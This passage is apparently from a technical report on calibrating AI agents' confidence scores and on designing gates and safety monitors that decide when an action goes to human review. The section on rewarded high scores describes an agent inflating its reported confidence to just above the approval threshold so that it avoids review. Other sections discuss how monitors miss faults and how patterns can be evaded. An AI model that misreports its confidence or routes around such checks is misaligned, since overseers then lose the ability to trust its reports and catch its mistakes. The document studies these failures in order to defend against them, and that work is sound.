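| Always 0.916 | $4,200 | $4,440 |

When the number of reviews is fixed, the gate sends the requests with the lowest scores to the reviewer, so only the order of the scores matters. Halving every score doesn't change which requests are sent. The constant score doesn't rank the requests, so the gate has to pick 300 at random.

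A threshold calculated from costs needs calibrated scores, because it compares each score with a number that has a meaning in dollars. The halved scores all fall below 0.90, so the shop reviews everything. The constant score leads the shop to act on everything, which costs $800 less than reviewing everything but misses the $2,000 that good ranking would save. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of constant score to show that calibration alone doesn't make a score informative.

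Calibration is usually fixable afterwards with enough past cases, but ranking is harder to improve. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, prove that any correction that keeps the scores in the same order also keeps the same cases below the cut-off at a given coverage. In their tests on photographs in 100 categories, rescaling the scores improved calibration but barely improved the ranking. Averaging five separately trained networks improved the ranking most, because it changed which photographs got the low scores.

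A confidence score can identify errors very accurately, yet acting on it may not correct them. In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, Sethi (2026) tested a small model on household tasks in a text simulation. One check scored each proposed action by how often the model repeated it when the prompt was reworded, and replaced low-scoring actions with a new sample. The scores had an AUROC of 0.990, but the model succeeded on the same 11 of 30 tasks with and without the check. Using the check took 4.6 times as many model calls.

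### Measuring calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts decisions into bins by score, takes the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of decisions in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of decisions) × |accuracy − average score|.

Suppose the refund agent overstates every chance by 0.10, with a maximum score of 1.00. Each group of requests falls into its own bin:

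| Requests | Share | Accuracy | Score | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.70 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| Middling | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| Hard | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.010 |

The total is 0.044. The halved scores have an error of 0.458, while the constant score of 0.916 has an error of exactly zero. Anyone choosing between those two by this measure would pick the constant score, even though it is the same for good and bad decisions.

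The measured error also depends on where the bin boundaries fall. Suppose an agent gives 100 requests a score of 0.92 and gets 99 right, then gives another 100 a score of 0.98 and gets 91 right. In a single bin from 0.90 to 1.00, the average score and the accuracy are both 0.95, so the error is zero. With a boundary at 0.95, the score and the accuracy differ by 0.07 in each bin. The single bin hides that the agent was less accurate on the requests it scored higher.

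The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. For the refunds it is 0.063 with the true chances, 0.077 with the constant score and 0.276 with the halved scores. Poor calibration and poor ranking both raise the Brier score, but it also falls when the agent makes fewer mistakes, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

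### What a biased score costs the shop

Overconfidence of 0.10, the example used earlier, costs the shop an extra $500. Other biases have quite different effects:

| Bias | Scores (easy, middling, hard) | Requests the agent decides | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.88, 0.75, 0.50 | None | $5,000 |
| −0.05 | 0.93, 0.80, 0.55 | Easy | $2,200 |
| +0.04 | 1.00, 0.89, 0.64 | Easy | $2,200 |
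| +0.10 | 1.00, 0.95, 0.70 | Easy and middling | $2,700 |
| +0.30 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.90 | All | $4,200 |

A bias in the confidence score matters only when it moves a group of requests across the threshold. In this shop, underconfidence of 0.10 costs over five times as much as overconfidence of 0.10, because it sends 700 easy requests to a reviewer. If a mistake cost $5,000 instead of $50, overconfidence would cost more.

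If the shop discovers the +0.10 bias, it can raise the threshold to 0.97 and get back to $2,200, because the easy requests still score higher than the middling ones. Severe overconfidence can ruin the ranking as well as the calibration. At a bias of +0.15, both groups reach the maximum score of 1.00, and no threshold can separate them.

### How well calibrated language models are

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed that the neural networks of the time were poorly calibrated. With commercial language models, developers also often can't see the internal probabilities and have to prompt the model to state its confidence in words.

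ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, did this with 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them deliberately unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was one of the newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident in all four categories of question, so overconfidence isn't universal.

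Agents do much worse when they judge whole tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 100 tasks that required changes to several files of a software project. A second copy of the same model then inspected the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
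|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The estimates were far too high and ranked the tasks little better than chance. Estimates made before the work began ranked them slightly better for all three models, perhaps because a plausible patch is reassuring to read, though with 100 tasks the differences could be noise. Doubts that arose during the work didn't help predict failure either. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed.

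*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found overconfidence in agents built on GPT-5.1, with calibration errors between 0.24 and 0.66 on five benchmarks. All of these tests used models released before mid-2026. Newer models were not always better calibrated, so calibration needs to be measured separately for each model.

In a long task, calibrated confidence scores for each step don't guarantee a calibrated score for the whole. Lin and colleagues prove this with a coin. Suppose two steps both succeed if the same coin flip lands heads. Each has a 50% chance, so a score of 0.50 is calibrated for each step, and multiplying the scores gives 0.25. But the steps succeed or fail together, so the true chance that both succeed is 0.50. If the second step succeeds on tails instead, the product is still 0.25, but the true chance is zero.

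If all ten steps of a task must succeed and each succeeds 95% of the time, multiplying those rates puts the chance of completing the task at 0.60. The true chance could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95, depending on how often the steps fail together. A gate that multiplies step scores could therefore defer a task that should run. In tests of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number alone, and that averaging over all steps hid overconfidence late in the task.

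### Repairing the numbers

Temperature scaling, which Rabanser and Papernot credit to Guo and colleagues, is the most widely used correction. A classifier computes a raw score z for each option and turns these scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number T first:

probability of option j = exp(z_j / T) / sum over all options k of exp(z_k / T).

A value of T above 1 spreads the probability more evenly across the options. For order 1182, setting T = 2 changes the probabilities from 0.64, 0.21, 0.11 and 0.04 to 0.45, 0.26, 0.19 and 0.11. Refunding is still the first choice, but with less confidence. The developer picks the T that best fits a set of labelled cases from outside the training data.

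Temperature scaling never changes the order of the options within a request, but it can change how requests rank against each other by confidence. Suppose two requests both have a top probability of 0.60. In the first, one other option has the remaining 0.40, and in the second, three other options share it equally. At a temperature of T = 2, the top probability falls to 0.55 in the first request and 0.41 in the second. Rabanser and Papernot found that such changes improve the ranking only slightly.

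Temperature scaling needs the raw scores for a fixed list of options. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) notes how hard it is to apply to free-form text, and instead trains a separate calibrator on features of an agent's whole run. Platt scaling is simpler and works with any single score s, including a stated percentage. It fits an S-shaped curve,

corrected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b))),

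by choosing a and b to match past outcomes. With only two numbers to choose, it can correct a general tendency to overstate confidence but not every pattern of error.

Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates, which reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. The ranking stayed close to chance, so the corrected scores have to cluster around the overall success rate of 35%. A gate with a threshold of 0.90 would then send almost every patch to a person. That is the right decision when about two-thirds of patches fail and the scores give little indication of which ones, but it means the agent no longer reduces the number of reviews people have to do.

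Training can do more than rescale a model's confidence scores. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training a model to state calibrated confidence mainly lowered its confidence in wrong answers, rather than lowering every score equally.

### Conformal thresholds

Unlike temperature and Platt scaling, conformal methods give a guarantee about new cases, provided those cases are drawn in the same way as the past ones. The shop takes 99 past requests with known answers and records the probability the agent gave the right option in each. It sorts these from highest to lowest and takes the 90th, which might be 0.20. For every new request, it then lists all options with a probability of at least 0.20. On average, the list will include the right option for at least 90% of new requests.

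The list will contain the right option at least 90% of the time, even if the scores aren't calibrated. If the new request comes from the same source as the old ones, its right option is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90. This assumes the requests are exchangeable, which means that shuffling the old and new ones would not change their statistics.

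An automated system can act when only one option scores above the cut-off and defer to a person when more than one does. For order 1182, refund scores 0.64 and replace scores 0.21, both above the cut-off, so a person decides.

The guarantee covers all requests taken together, not the subset the agent decides. If 70% of requests have a list with one option, and the 10% that fail are all among them, the error rate among automatic decisions could be 10/70, or 14.3%. A shop that cares about selective risk has to control that rate directly. The guarantee also doesn't cover any single group on its own, such as furniture claims.

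| Method | Data it needs | What it provides | When the cases change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Raw scores for every option, with labelled cases | Approximate calibration on similar cases | The old T may be wrong for the new cases |
| Platt scaling | Any single score, with labelled cases | Approximate calibration on similar cases | The curve still reflects the old success rate |
| Conformal threshold | Labelled cases exchangeable with new ones | The right option is on the list at a chosen rate, on average | The guarantee no longer holds |

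Suppose a fifth of the shop's requests start to come from a new product line, and the list misses the right option in 40% of those. The overall miss rate rises from 10% to 16%, and the method does not detect the change. Rabanser and Papernot found that ranking also got worse as they corrupted images more heavily or used medical scans from a different hospital. Agents face this problem even in a stable business. Lin and colleagues point out that the steps of a run are not exchangeable, because each step depends on the ones before it.

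High thresholds also take a lot of data to check. For the $2,000 cameras, the agent should act only when its confidence is above 0.9975. To be 95% sure that its decisions are that reliable, the shop would need to see about 1,200 correct decisions in a row. Most shops don't sell that many of these cameras, let alone refund that many.

### Acting on the estimate

A model that decides when to escalate needs a good estimate of its accuracy and a sensible rule for using that estimate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured both in eight models, with records of people's decisions: whether hotel guests cancelled, whether lenders approved loans, whether raters called a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred.

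Each model's estimate of its own accuracy was inferred from how often it escalated. If a model escalates 30% of cases when told nothing about its accuracy, and also 30% when told its accuracy is 85%, its implied estimate is 85%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Their average implied estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. Individual estimates are rough because the method is indirect and, for some models, escalation didn't fall steadily as the stated accuracy rose.

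GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an implied estimate of 80% and an accuracy of 78%. But its estimate was as much as 38 percentage points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one toxic-comment condition. An organization that checked only the average would approve a gate that defers far too many loans and far too few comments.

The accuracy at which each model escalated half the time was largely unrelated to its overconfidence. Model size didn't predict this accuracy either. It was 56% for the smaller Qwen3.5 model and 81% for the larger one.

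Stating the costs and allowing more reasoning worked best together. The table shows how often two models, given the accuracy hint, made the cheaper choice when a mistake cost four times as much as an escalation:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

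More reasoning alone didn't help Qwen, because its predictions improved but it also escalated less. The benefit of fine-tuning carried over to new material. After fine-tuning on three of the datasets, Qwen made the right choice every time on the fourth, which covered film preferences.

Fine-tuning taught Qwen the rule but not how to estimate its own accuracy. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. Even its score of about 84% overstates how well it did, because when a mistake costs 50 times as much as an escalation, the threshold is 98% and any of those made-up numbers leads to the same choice. At a cost ratio of four, where the threshold is 75%, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

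### When a high score is rewarded

The errors described so far arise without any incentive to misreport confidence, but training can create one. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) study what happens when training rewards an agent both for accurate confidence and for acting without approval. Let p be the true chance of success and r the confidence the agent reports. Training penalises inaccurate reports with the Brier score, weighted by w_C, and rewards approved actions, weighted by w_A.

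Take first a gate with a linear approval rule, which approves an action with probability r. If a successful approval is worth 1, the part of the expected reward that depends on r is

−w_C × (r − p)² + w_A × r.

Its slope is −2 × w_C × (r − p) + w_A. Setting that to zero gives the best report:

r = p + w_A / (2 × w_C).

The agent maximizes its reward by overstating its confidence by w_A / (2w_C), with the stated confidence capped at 1. A small overstatement adds little penalty, because the penalty grows with the square of the error, but it increases approvals right away. If the weight on acting alone is a fifth of the weight on accuracy, the overstatement is 0.10, the same bias that cost the shop $500.

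Most gates have a sharp threshold t instead. A small overstatement that stays below t gains nothing, so the agent should either report the truth or report exactly t. For a case below the threshold, reporting t pays if

w_A / w_C > (t − p)².

| Request | True chance | Smallest w_A / w_C at which reporting 0.90 pays |
|---|---|---|
| Middling | 0.85 | 0.0025 |
| Order 1182 | 0.64 | 0.0676 |
| Hard | 0.60 | 0.09 |

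At a ratio of 0.2, every refund request gets a score of at least 0.90. The gate approves all 1,000, and the shop pays $4,200, the same as it would with no gate. Rescaling the scores afterwards can't fix this, because the middling and hard requests now have the same score. So it is worth checking the logs for a cluster of scores just above the threshold.

An agent can learn to inflate its confidence reports without intending to deceive, because training favours whatever earns more reward, and here inflated reports do. Under a sharp threshold t, though, a learner that changes its reports only a little at a time could stay honest, since it gains nothing until a report reaches t.

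Lovén and colleagues conclude that if some of an agent's best actions have a chance of success below the threshold, the agent can't always do all three of the following: choose the most useful action, report its true chance of success, and act alone. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because an honest score below the threshold leads to a deferral. Their result on the size of the incentive is more useful.

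Their experiment used Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, on 100 arithmetic, factual and programming tasks. They generated up to 32 answers per task, computed a confidence score for each from the model's word probabilities, and selected the answer with the highest combined reward. They repeated this for 540 combinations of settings. With no reward for autonomy, selecting from 32 answers halved the Brier score. With autonomy weighted four times as heavily as accuracy, the Brier score was 41% worse than with no autonomy reward. On tasks where the model's accuracy was below the 0.70 threshold, 65.8% of the selected scores fell between 0.70 and 0.80, compared with 18.6% without selection and 19.2% with random selection. Two other small models gave similar results.

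The selection step had access to the right answers and applied exactly the reward in the theory, so the experiment mostly confirms that the arithmetic works on real model outputs. It doesn't show that a model trained this way would learn to inflate its scores, or that any deployed agent does.

The paper proposes several remedies. One is to have the score produced by a second model that gets no reward for approvals. That model must know as much as the agent about the chance of success. Another is to decide in advance which cases go to a competent person and to enforce honest reporting, which requires a way to catch dishonest reports. By the paper's formula, about 600 comparable cases with known outcomes are enough to detect scores overstated by 0.10 with error rates of 5%, and about 2,400 are enough for an overstatement of 0.05.

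The shop could also raise the threshold to allow for the inflation. If it wants to approve only requests with a true chance of at least 0.90, it should demand a score of

0.90 + √(w_A / w_C).

At a ratio of 0.0025 the threshold is 0.95, and an agent with a true chance of 0.85 no longer gains by overstating it. At a ratio of 0.01 the threshold reaches 1.00, and at higher ratios no threshold separates the good requests from the bad. The remedy therefore works only when the reward for autonomy is very small, and separating the roles seems better for most systems.

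### Whether more signals make calibration easier

A second signal can filter out the cases where the confidence score is wrong. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) develops this idea and gives an example of a score that is miscalibrated overall but perfectly calibrated on the cases a second feature selects.

Suppose 50 of the 700 easy refund requests come from a new product line. The agent scores them at 0.98 but is right on only 60%. Its accuracy across all 700 is 95.3%, so recalibrating would lower the score from 0.98 to 0.953. That is still above the 0.90 threshold, so the gate would approve all 700 requests, at an expected cost of $1,650. If the gate instead sends the new product line to a person, the expected cost is $900, with $650 for mistakes and $250 for reviews. The score of 0.98 is accurate for the other 650 requests, so it doesn't need recalibrating.

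The product line, the price of an item and the customer's permission are facts from the shop's records. They can be out of date or wrong, but they aren't probabilities and need no calibration. Using them makes the decision to hand off depend less on the confidence score, and an agent can't change them by reporting more confidence.

Signals that are themselves estimates, such as a novelty ratio, a predicted loss or a probability of harm, also each need past cases to check them against, as the risk score in NEXUS did. Three yes-or-no signals divide the cases into eight groups. With 1,000 labelled requests, the groups would average 125 requests each. A group of that size with 98% accuracy would contain two or three mistakes, too few to measure its error rate well.

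Several estimates from similar models may also share errors. Kaddour and colleagues found that in 87% of cases, their three coding models agreed before the work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Taking the lower of GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates from before and after the work reduced its calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32, while Platt scaling of the later estimate alone reduced it to 0.01. Collecting more estimates may also distract an agent from its task. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, the average success rate fell from 28.6% with the simplest method of reporting uncertainty to 27.0% with the most elaborate.

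Rabanser and Papernot describe a test of whether another estimate of correctness is worth having. The shop trains a second model to predict, from everything the gate can observe, whether each of the agent's past decisions was wrong, then tests it on cases kept out of training. If the second model is no better than the confidence score at finding mistakes, the shop can drop the extra estimates.

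## Adding signals up or letting each one stop the action

In the earlier refund example, the customer only asked about a refund, but the agent proposed to pay it. The gate checks for three yes-or-no warnings: the customer hasn't authorised a refund, the product line is new, or the photos don't match the item on the order. Only the first applies here, and whether the shop pays depends on how the gate combines the three.

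Suppose the weighted score gives the warnings weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and stops the action if those that apply add up to at least 0.60. The veto rule stops it if any warning applies. A learned combination takes its weights from past cases with known outcomes, often by logistic regression. In this example, the fitted chance that a payment is wrong is

1 / (1 + exp(4 − 1.5a − b − 2c)),

where a, b and c are 1 if the corresponding warning applies and 0 if not. With reviews at $5 and mistakes at $50, the gate should stop any payment with more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

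| Warnings that apply | Weighted score | Veto rule | Learned combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00, pay | Pay | 1.8%, pay |
| No authorisation | 0.45, pay | Stop | 7.6%, pay |
| New product | 0.30, pay | Stop | 4.7%, pay |
| Photo mismatch | 0.25, pay | Stop | 11.9%, stop |
| New product and photo mismatch | 0.55, pay | Stop | 26.9%, stop |
| No authorisation and new product | 0.75, stop | Stop | 18.2%, stop |

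With these weights, no single warning can stop a payment, even if it is certain. The two smaller warnings can't stop one together either.

The learned combination corrects one of the designer's mistakes by giving a photo mismatch more weight than the other two signals. But it also pays the unauthorised refund. In the invented history behind these numbers, most customers who only asked about a refund were happy to get one, so payments made without authorisation were rarely recorded as wrong.

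### A test of the weighted score

Zabolotnii's *Trust Is Not a Score* uses an example from a software vendor's introductory documentation as a test case. The example quarantines a message when a weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be asking for someone's credentials scores 0.38 on that signal alone and gets through. Elsewhere, the same vendor recommends a separate threshold for each hazard.

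Zabolotnii tested the two rules on file changes proposed by a coding agent. Three detectors looked for changes outside the permitted files, exposed secrets and weakened tests. The test set had 174 constructed cases, half of them faulty changes and half similar but harmless ones. The correct response was to block 63 of the 87 faulty changes and send the other 24 to human review. An earlier version of the study reported 280 cases, but most were near-copies of one another, so Zabolotnii rebuilt the set and published the correction in October 2026.

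| Rule | Admitted, should be blocked (of 63) | Admitted, needs review (of 24) | Harmless changes refused (of 87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted score, vendor's example settings | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Weighted score, best settings in hindsight | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Basic permission check | 38 | 24 | 0 |

The weighted score with the example settings caught only seven faulty changes. All seven were the one type of fault that could set off two detectors at once, which had weights of 0.45 and 0.25.

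The veto rule's zeros come from a rerun of cases that had already exposed gaps in one of its detectors. In the first run on the rebuilt set, the rule admitted 7 of the 24 changes that needed review, because that detector didn't cover them. Zabolotnii then improved the detector and ran the same cases again.

With its best settings, the weighted score made the same decision as the veto rule on every case, before and after the improvement. Zabolotnii tried six arrangements of the weights with 19 thresholds each, for 114 combinations. The 30 that matched the veto rule all had thresholds no higher than the smallest weight, 0.25.

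### Why the smallest weight matters

Zabolotnii proves that the weighted score and the veto rule agree on every case if and only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. The proof requires four conditions:

- Every signal is either 0 or 1.
- Both rules use the same signals, and the veto rule stops an action when at least one of them is 1.
- The weights and the threshold are all positive.
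- For each signal, there is some case in which it is the only one equal to 1.

The two rules agree on every case if the threshold is above zero and no higher than the smallest weight. When no signal is 1, the sum is zero, which is below the threshold, so both rules allow the action. When any signal is 1, its weight alone is enough to reach the threshold, so both rules stop the action.

For the other direction, suppose the threshold is higher than some signal's weight. By the fourth condition, there is a case in which only that signal is 1. The sum then equals that signal's weight, which is below the threshold, so the weighted score allows the action while the veto rule stops it.

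A weighted score can work as a veto rule only if it is set so that no signal can make up for another, and the weights then have no effect on the decision.

Besanson (2026), in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, reaches an equivalent result for scores that add up passed checks instead of warnings. The other checks can outvote a failed one exactly when their combined weights can reach the threshold. With three checks worth 1 point each and a threshold of 2.5, one failure leaves at most 2 points, so it always stops the action. An early draft of the paper claimed that weighted scores always allow a failed check to be outvoted, but a reviewer produced this counterexample.

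The two methods are no longer equivalent when signals are graded. At a threshold of 0.25, a warning of 0.85 on the signal with a weight of 0.25 adds only 0.21 to the score, so by itself it doesn't stop the action. Three warnings of 0.30 give a weighted score of 0.30, which stops an action that separate cut-offs of 0.50 would have allowed. The second difference can favor the weighted score, because several weak signs of trouble may together be good evidence.

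### No rule makes up for a missing detector

To test the detectors on unfamiliar cases, Zabolotnii had OpenAI's coding agent Codex write 124 more. Codex had the policy and a public description of the three checks, but not the gate, the earlier cases or any results. The veto rule admitted 35 of the 79 faulty changes and refused 1 of the 45 harmless ones. The weighted score admitted the same 35 with the best settings and 78 with the example settings.

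Zabolotnii examined all 35. Two got through only because of a defect in the test set-up. Eleven contained dummy credentials that the detector ignores by design, and six weakened tests in ways the detector was not meant to cover. The other 16 were real failures: one change outside the permitted files, seven exposed credentials and eight disabled tests. Excluding the 17 cases the detectors were not meant to catch, the gate missed 16 of 62, or 26%, with a plausible range of 17% to 38%.

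If no detector responds to a fault, every signal is 0 and both rules allow the action. Lowering the vendor's threshold stopped 43 more of the faulty changes, but after that only better detectors could have stopped more. Besanson similarly shows that a combination of checks detects only what at least one of them detects.

Two smaller tests examined what information a gate has to store. The first used 18 scripted sequences in which, for example, the facts changed after a reviewer had approved an action. Zabolotnii's full design gave the intended response in all 18, while a veto rule that used only the current signals did in 12. A version that kept accepting old approvals got 13 right, and one that treated a reviewer as always available got 16. The second test had 72 attempts to merge code. The full design and a separately written system with the same features both matched every label, so the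 full design had no advantage over the other system.

Zabolotnii lists eight limits on these results:

- The study tests checks that Zabolotnii chose, and no independent authority established that they are the right ones.
- Zabolotnii wrote the 18 sequences and their expected answers.
- Two sessions of the same AI model labelled the merge attempts, so they may share errors.
- All the cases are synthetic and concern coding.
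- The theorem doesn't cover graded or noisy signals.
- Two refusals among 87 constructed harmless changes don't show how often refusals would occur in use, or what they would cost.
- The improved detector was tested on the cases that had exposed its gaps.
- The original gate is private, so outsiders can't rerun the main test.

The theorem holds regardless of these cases. The figure of 56 out of 63 is weak evidence of how often weighted scores fail in practice, because it depends heavily on how many of the constructed faults set off only one detector.

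### When adding up is the better rule

Engineers who combine reports from many cheap sensors have a strong argument for adding signals up. If the sensors give yes-or-no reports, make errors independently and have known error rates, the best possible rule is a weighted sum. Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*, survey this rule, known as the Chair–Varshney rule, and its many descendants. According to the derivation in *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013), the weight of each sensor is

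ln[(1 − miss rate) × (1 − false-alarm rate) / (miss rate × false-alarm rate)].

A detector that misses 40% of harmful actions and raises false alarms on 2% of harmless ones gets a weight of 4.3. If it missed only 10% of harmful actions, its weight would be 6.1.

Suppose a gate has three independent detectors of the first kind, and 1 action in 1,000 is harmful. Each warning multiplies the odds of harm by 0.60 / 0.02 = 30. Each detector that stays silent multiplies them by 0.40 / 0.98 = 0.41. If a review costs $5 and always catches the harm, the results are as follows:

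| Warnings | Chance that the action is harmful | Review is worthwhile if the harm would cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007% | $73,000 |
| 1 | 0.5% | $1,000 |
| 2 | 27% | $19 |
| 3 | 96% | $5 |

When a mistake costs $50, the gate should stop the action only if there are two warnings. A veto rule on every signal would be wasteful, because 199 out of 200 single warnings are false alarms. When a mistake costs $2,000, one warning is enough, so the best weighted sum becomes a veto rule, and the vendor's threshold of 0.60 would be too lax.

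This reasoning works for signals that are evidence of harm. Authorisation is different because it is a condition the action has to meet, and a familiar product with matching photos doesn't make the action authorised. So it makes sense to add up the evidence of harm but stop the action if any requirement is unmet.

*Epi-Logic* (2026) proposes this division. It combines seven graded signals in a weighted sum and keeps rule violations outside the sum, so their effect doesn't depend on the other signals' values. NEXUS, discussed earlier, also combines fixed rules with a risk score. Access-control software has long treated requirements this way. Besanson cites XACML, a standard language for access rules, which can let any denial override all permissions.

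### How false alarms accumulate

Under a veto rule, an action goes ahead only if every check passes it. Suppose five checks each raise false alarms on 2% of harmless actions, independently of one another. The share of harmless actions they stop together is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%.

Of the shop's 916 harmless decisions, one check would stop 18 and five would stop 88. At $5 per review, the four additional checks would add about $350 in unnecessary reviews. To cover that cost, they would have to catch at least eight more $50 mistakes, since reviewing each mistake also costs $5.

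To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 2%, the shop would have to limit each of the five checks to 0.4%. Stricter limits on false alarms usually mean more misses. It is also hard to verify that a check meets such a strict limit, because four false alarms in 1,000 harmless cases are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 1.0%.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) measured this trade-off on requests to a language model. Two of the monitors it tested, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, were each set to flag 1% of harmless requests. When a flag from either one was enough, the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless requests, slightly less than the 2.0% expected if their errors were independent. Together they missed 108 of the 344 requests they should have caught. When both were adjusted so that the pair flagged at most 1% of harmless requests, they missed 163.

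Averaging the two monitors' rankings of the requests, a form of adding up, reduced the misses to 133 at the same false-alarm rate. For gpt-oss-safeguard and another monitor, Latent Guard, averaging raised the misses from 190 to 211. Averaging also did worse for every pair that included Llama Guard 3, because it mixed that monitor's poor rankings with the better monitor's. An organization should compare the rules on its own detectors at the same false-alarm rate.

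### Misses on the same cases

Three checks that each miss 40% of harmful actions together miss 0.4³ = 6.4% if their misses are independent. If they all miss the same actions, they still miss 40%, and the second and third checks use resources and may add false alarms without catching anything more.

With independent errors and false-alarm rates of 2%, the choice of rule has a large effect:

| Warnings needed to stop an action | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
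|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Any two of three | 35.2% | 0.1% |
| All three | 78.4% | Below 0.001% |

If the checks always made the same errors, every row would read 40% and 2%, and the choice of rule would make no difference.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how much the misses of different checks overlap, using 560 agent actions that a gate should block. One check was a list of 174 text patterns, and the others were AI judges, language models that read a proposed action and give a verdict.

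| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent checks:

ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates).

This gives 3 for the three checks that each miss 40% if their misses are independent, and 1 if their misses coincide. It gives 1.3 for Yang's two judges and 2.1 for the patterns with one judge. Judges from different vendors overlapped about as much as judges from the same vendor, so choosing a second judge from another vendor seems to add little independence.

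A different kind of check can still perform poorly. The text patterns missed 52.9% of 87 actions involving cloud systems and other areas they weren't written for. On another team's collection of risky commands, where every check missed most cases, the patterns and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The cases didn't include an attacker who adapted to the gate, and someone who knew the patterns could write an action that matched none of them.

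AI judges' errors can overlap less. *Theoria* (2026) compared a system that checks reasoning step by step with two that judge a solution as a whole. At least one of the three was wrong on 15 problems, but all three were wrong on only 2. That is encouraging for combining different methods, though it is still more overlap than chance would produce. Each system had accepted 105 solutions, and even if each had an error rate of 15 in 105, independent errors would produce only about 0.3 shared failures on average.

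How a study counts referrals to a person can also change its conclusions. One of Yang's judges answered "review" for 47 of the 560 actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't, and the choice of how to count them reversed five of Yang's conclusions. The lower figure is right only if the reviewer then stops the action, which reviewers often fail to do.

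### The data a learned combination needs

With five graded signals, a veto rule needs five cut-offs, while a weighted score needs five weights and a threshold. A designer can set these numbers by hand without any labelled cases, but then has no evidence that they are good. Logistic regression replaces the designer's guesses with values fitted to past cases, but it needs enough cases in which each warning applied.

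Rare warnings are the main difficulty. If the shop has 40 past payments for which missing authorisation was the only warning, and 3 of them were wrong, the estimated risk is 7.5%, which is below the 10% limit, so the gate would pay. But the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 20%, and two more wrong payments would have reversed the decision. Even setting a single threshold takes more data than one might expect. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tests a fast AI judge that hands uncertain cases to a stronger one, reports that with about 100 labelled cases, a cautious estimate of the combined system's performance is several percentage points below its measured performance.

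Measurements in *RouteRec* (Zhou, Kalmykov and Feng, 2026) showed that added complexity wasn't worthwhile. The system chooses between film recommenders rather than between acting and asking a person, but it makes a similar decision about when to hand over a request. One part of the system picks one of four cheap recommenders. A learned gate then uses 31 measurements, including how much the cheap recommenders disagree, to decide whether an expensive language model should handle the request instead.

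The test covered 500 users, and the researchers held back one film for each. The hit rate is the share of users whose held-back film appeared in their top ten recommendations.

| Method | Hit rate | Requests that used the language model | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single recommender | 0.254 | 0% | 0.02 s |
| Learned choice between cheap recommenders | 0.223 | 0% | 0.02 s |
| The same, with the learned gate | 0.215 | 10.4% | 0.10 s |

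The gate made the system almost five times slower and generated an average of 1,350 tokens per request, without improving the recommendations. The fall from 0.223 to 0.215 is smaller than the variation between training runs, so it isn't good evidence that the gate made them worse. The gap between the whole learned system and a single recommender, the keyword-matching formula BM25, is larger than this fall.

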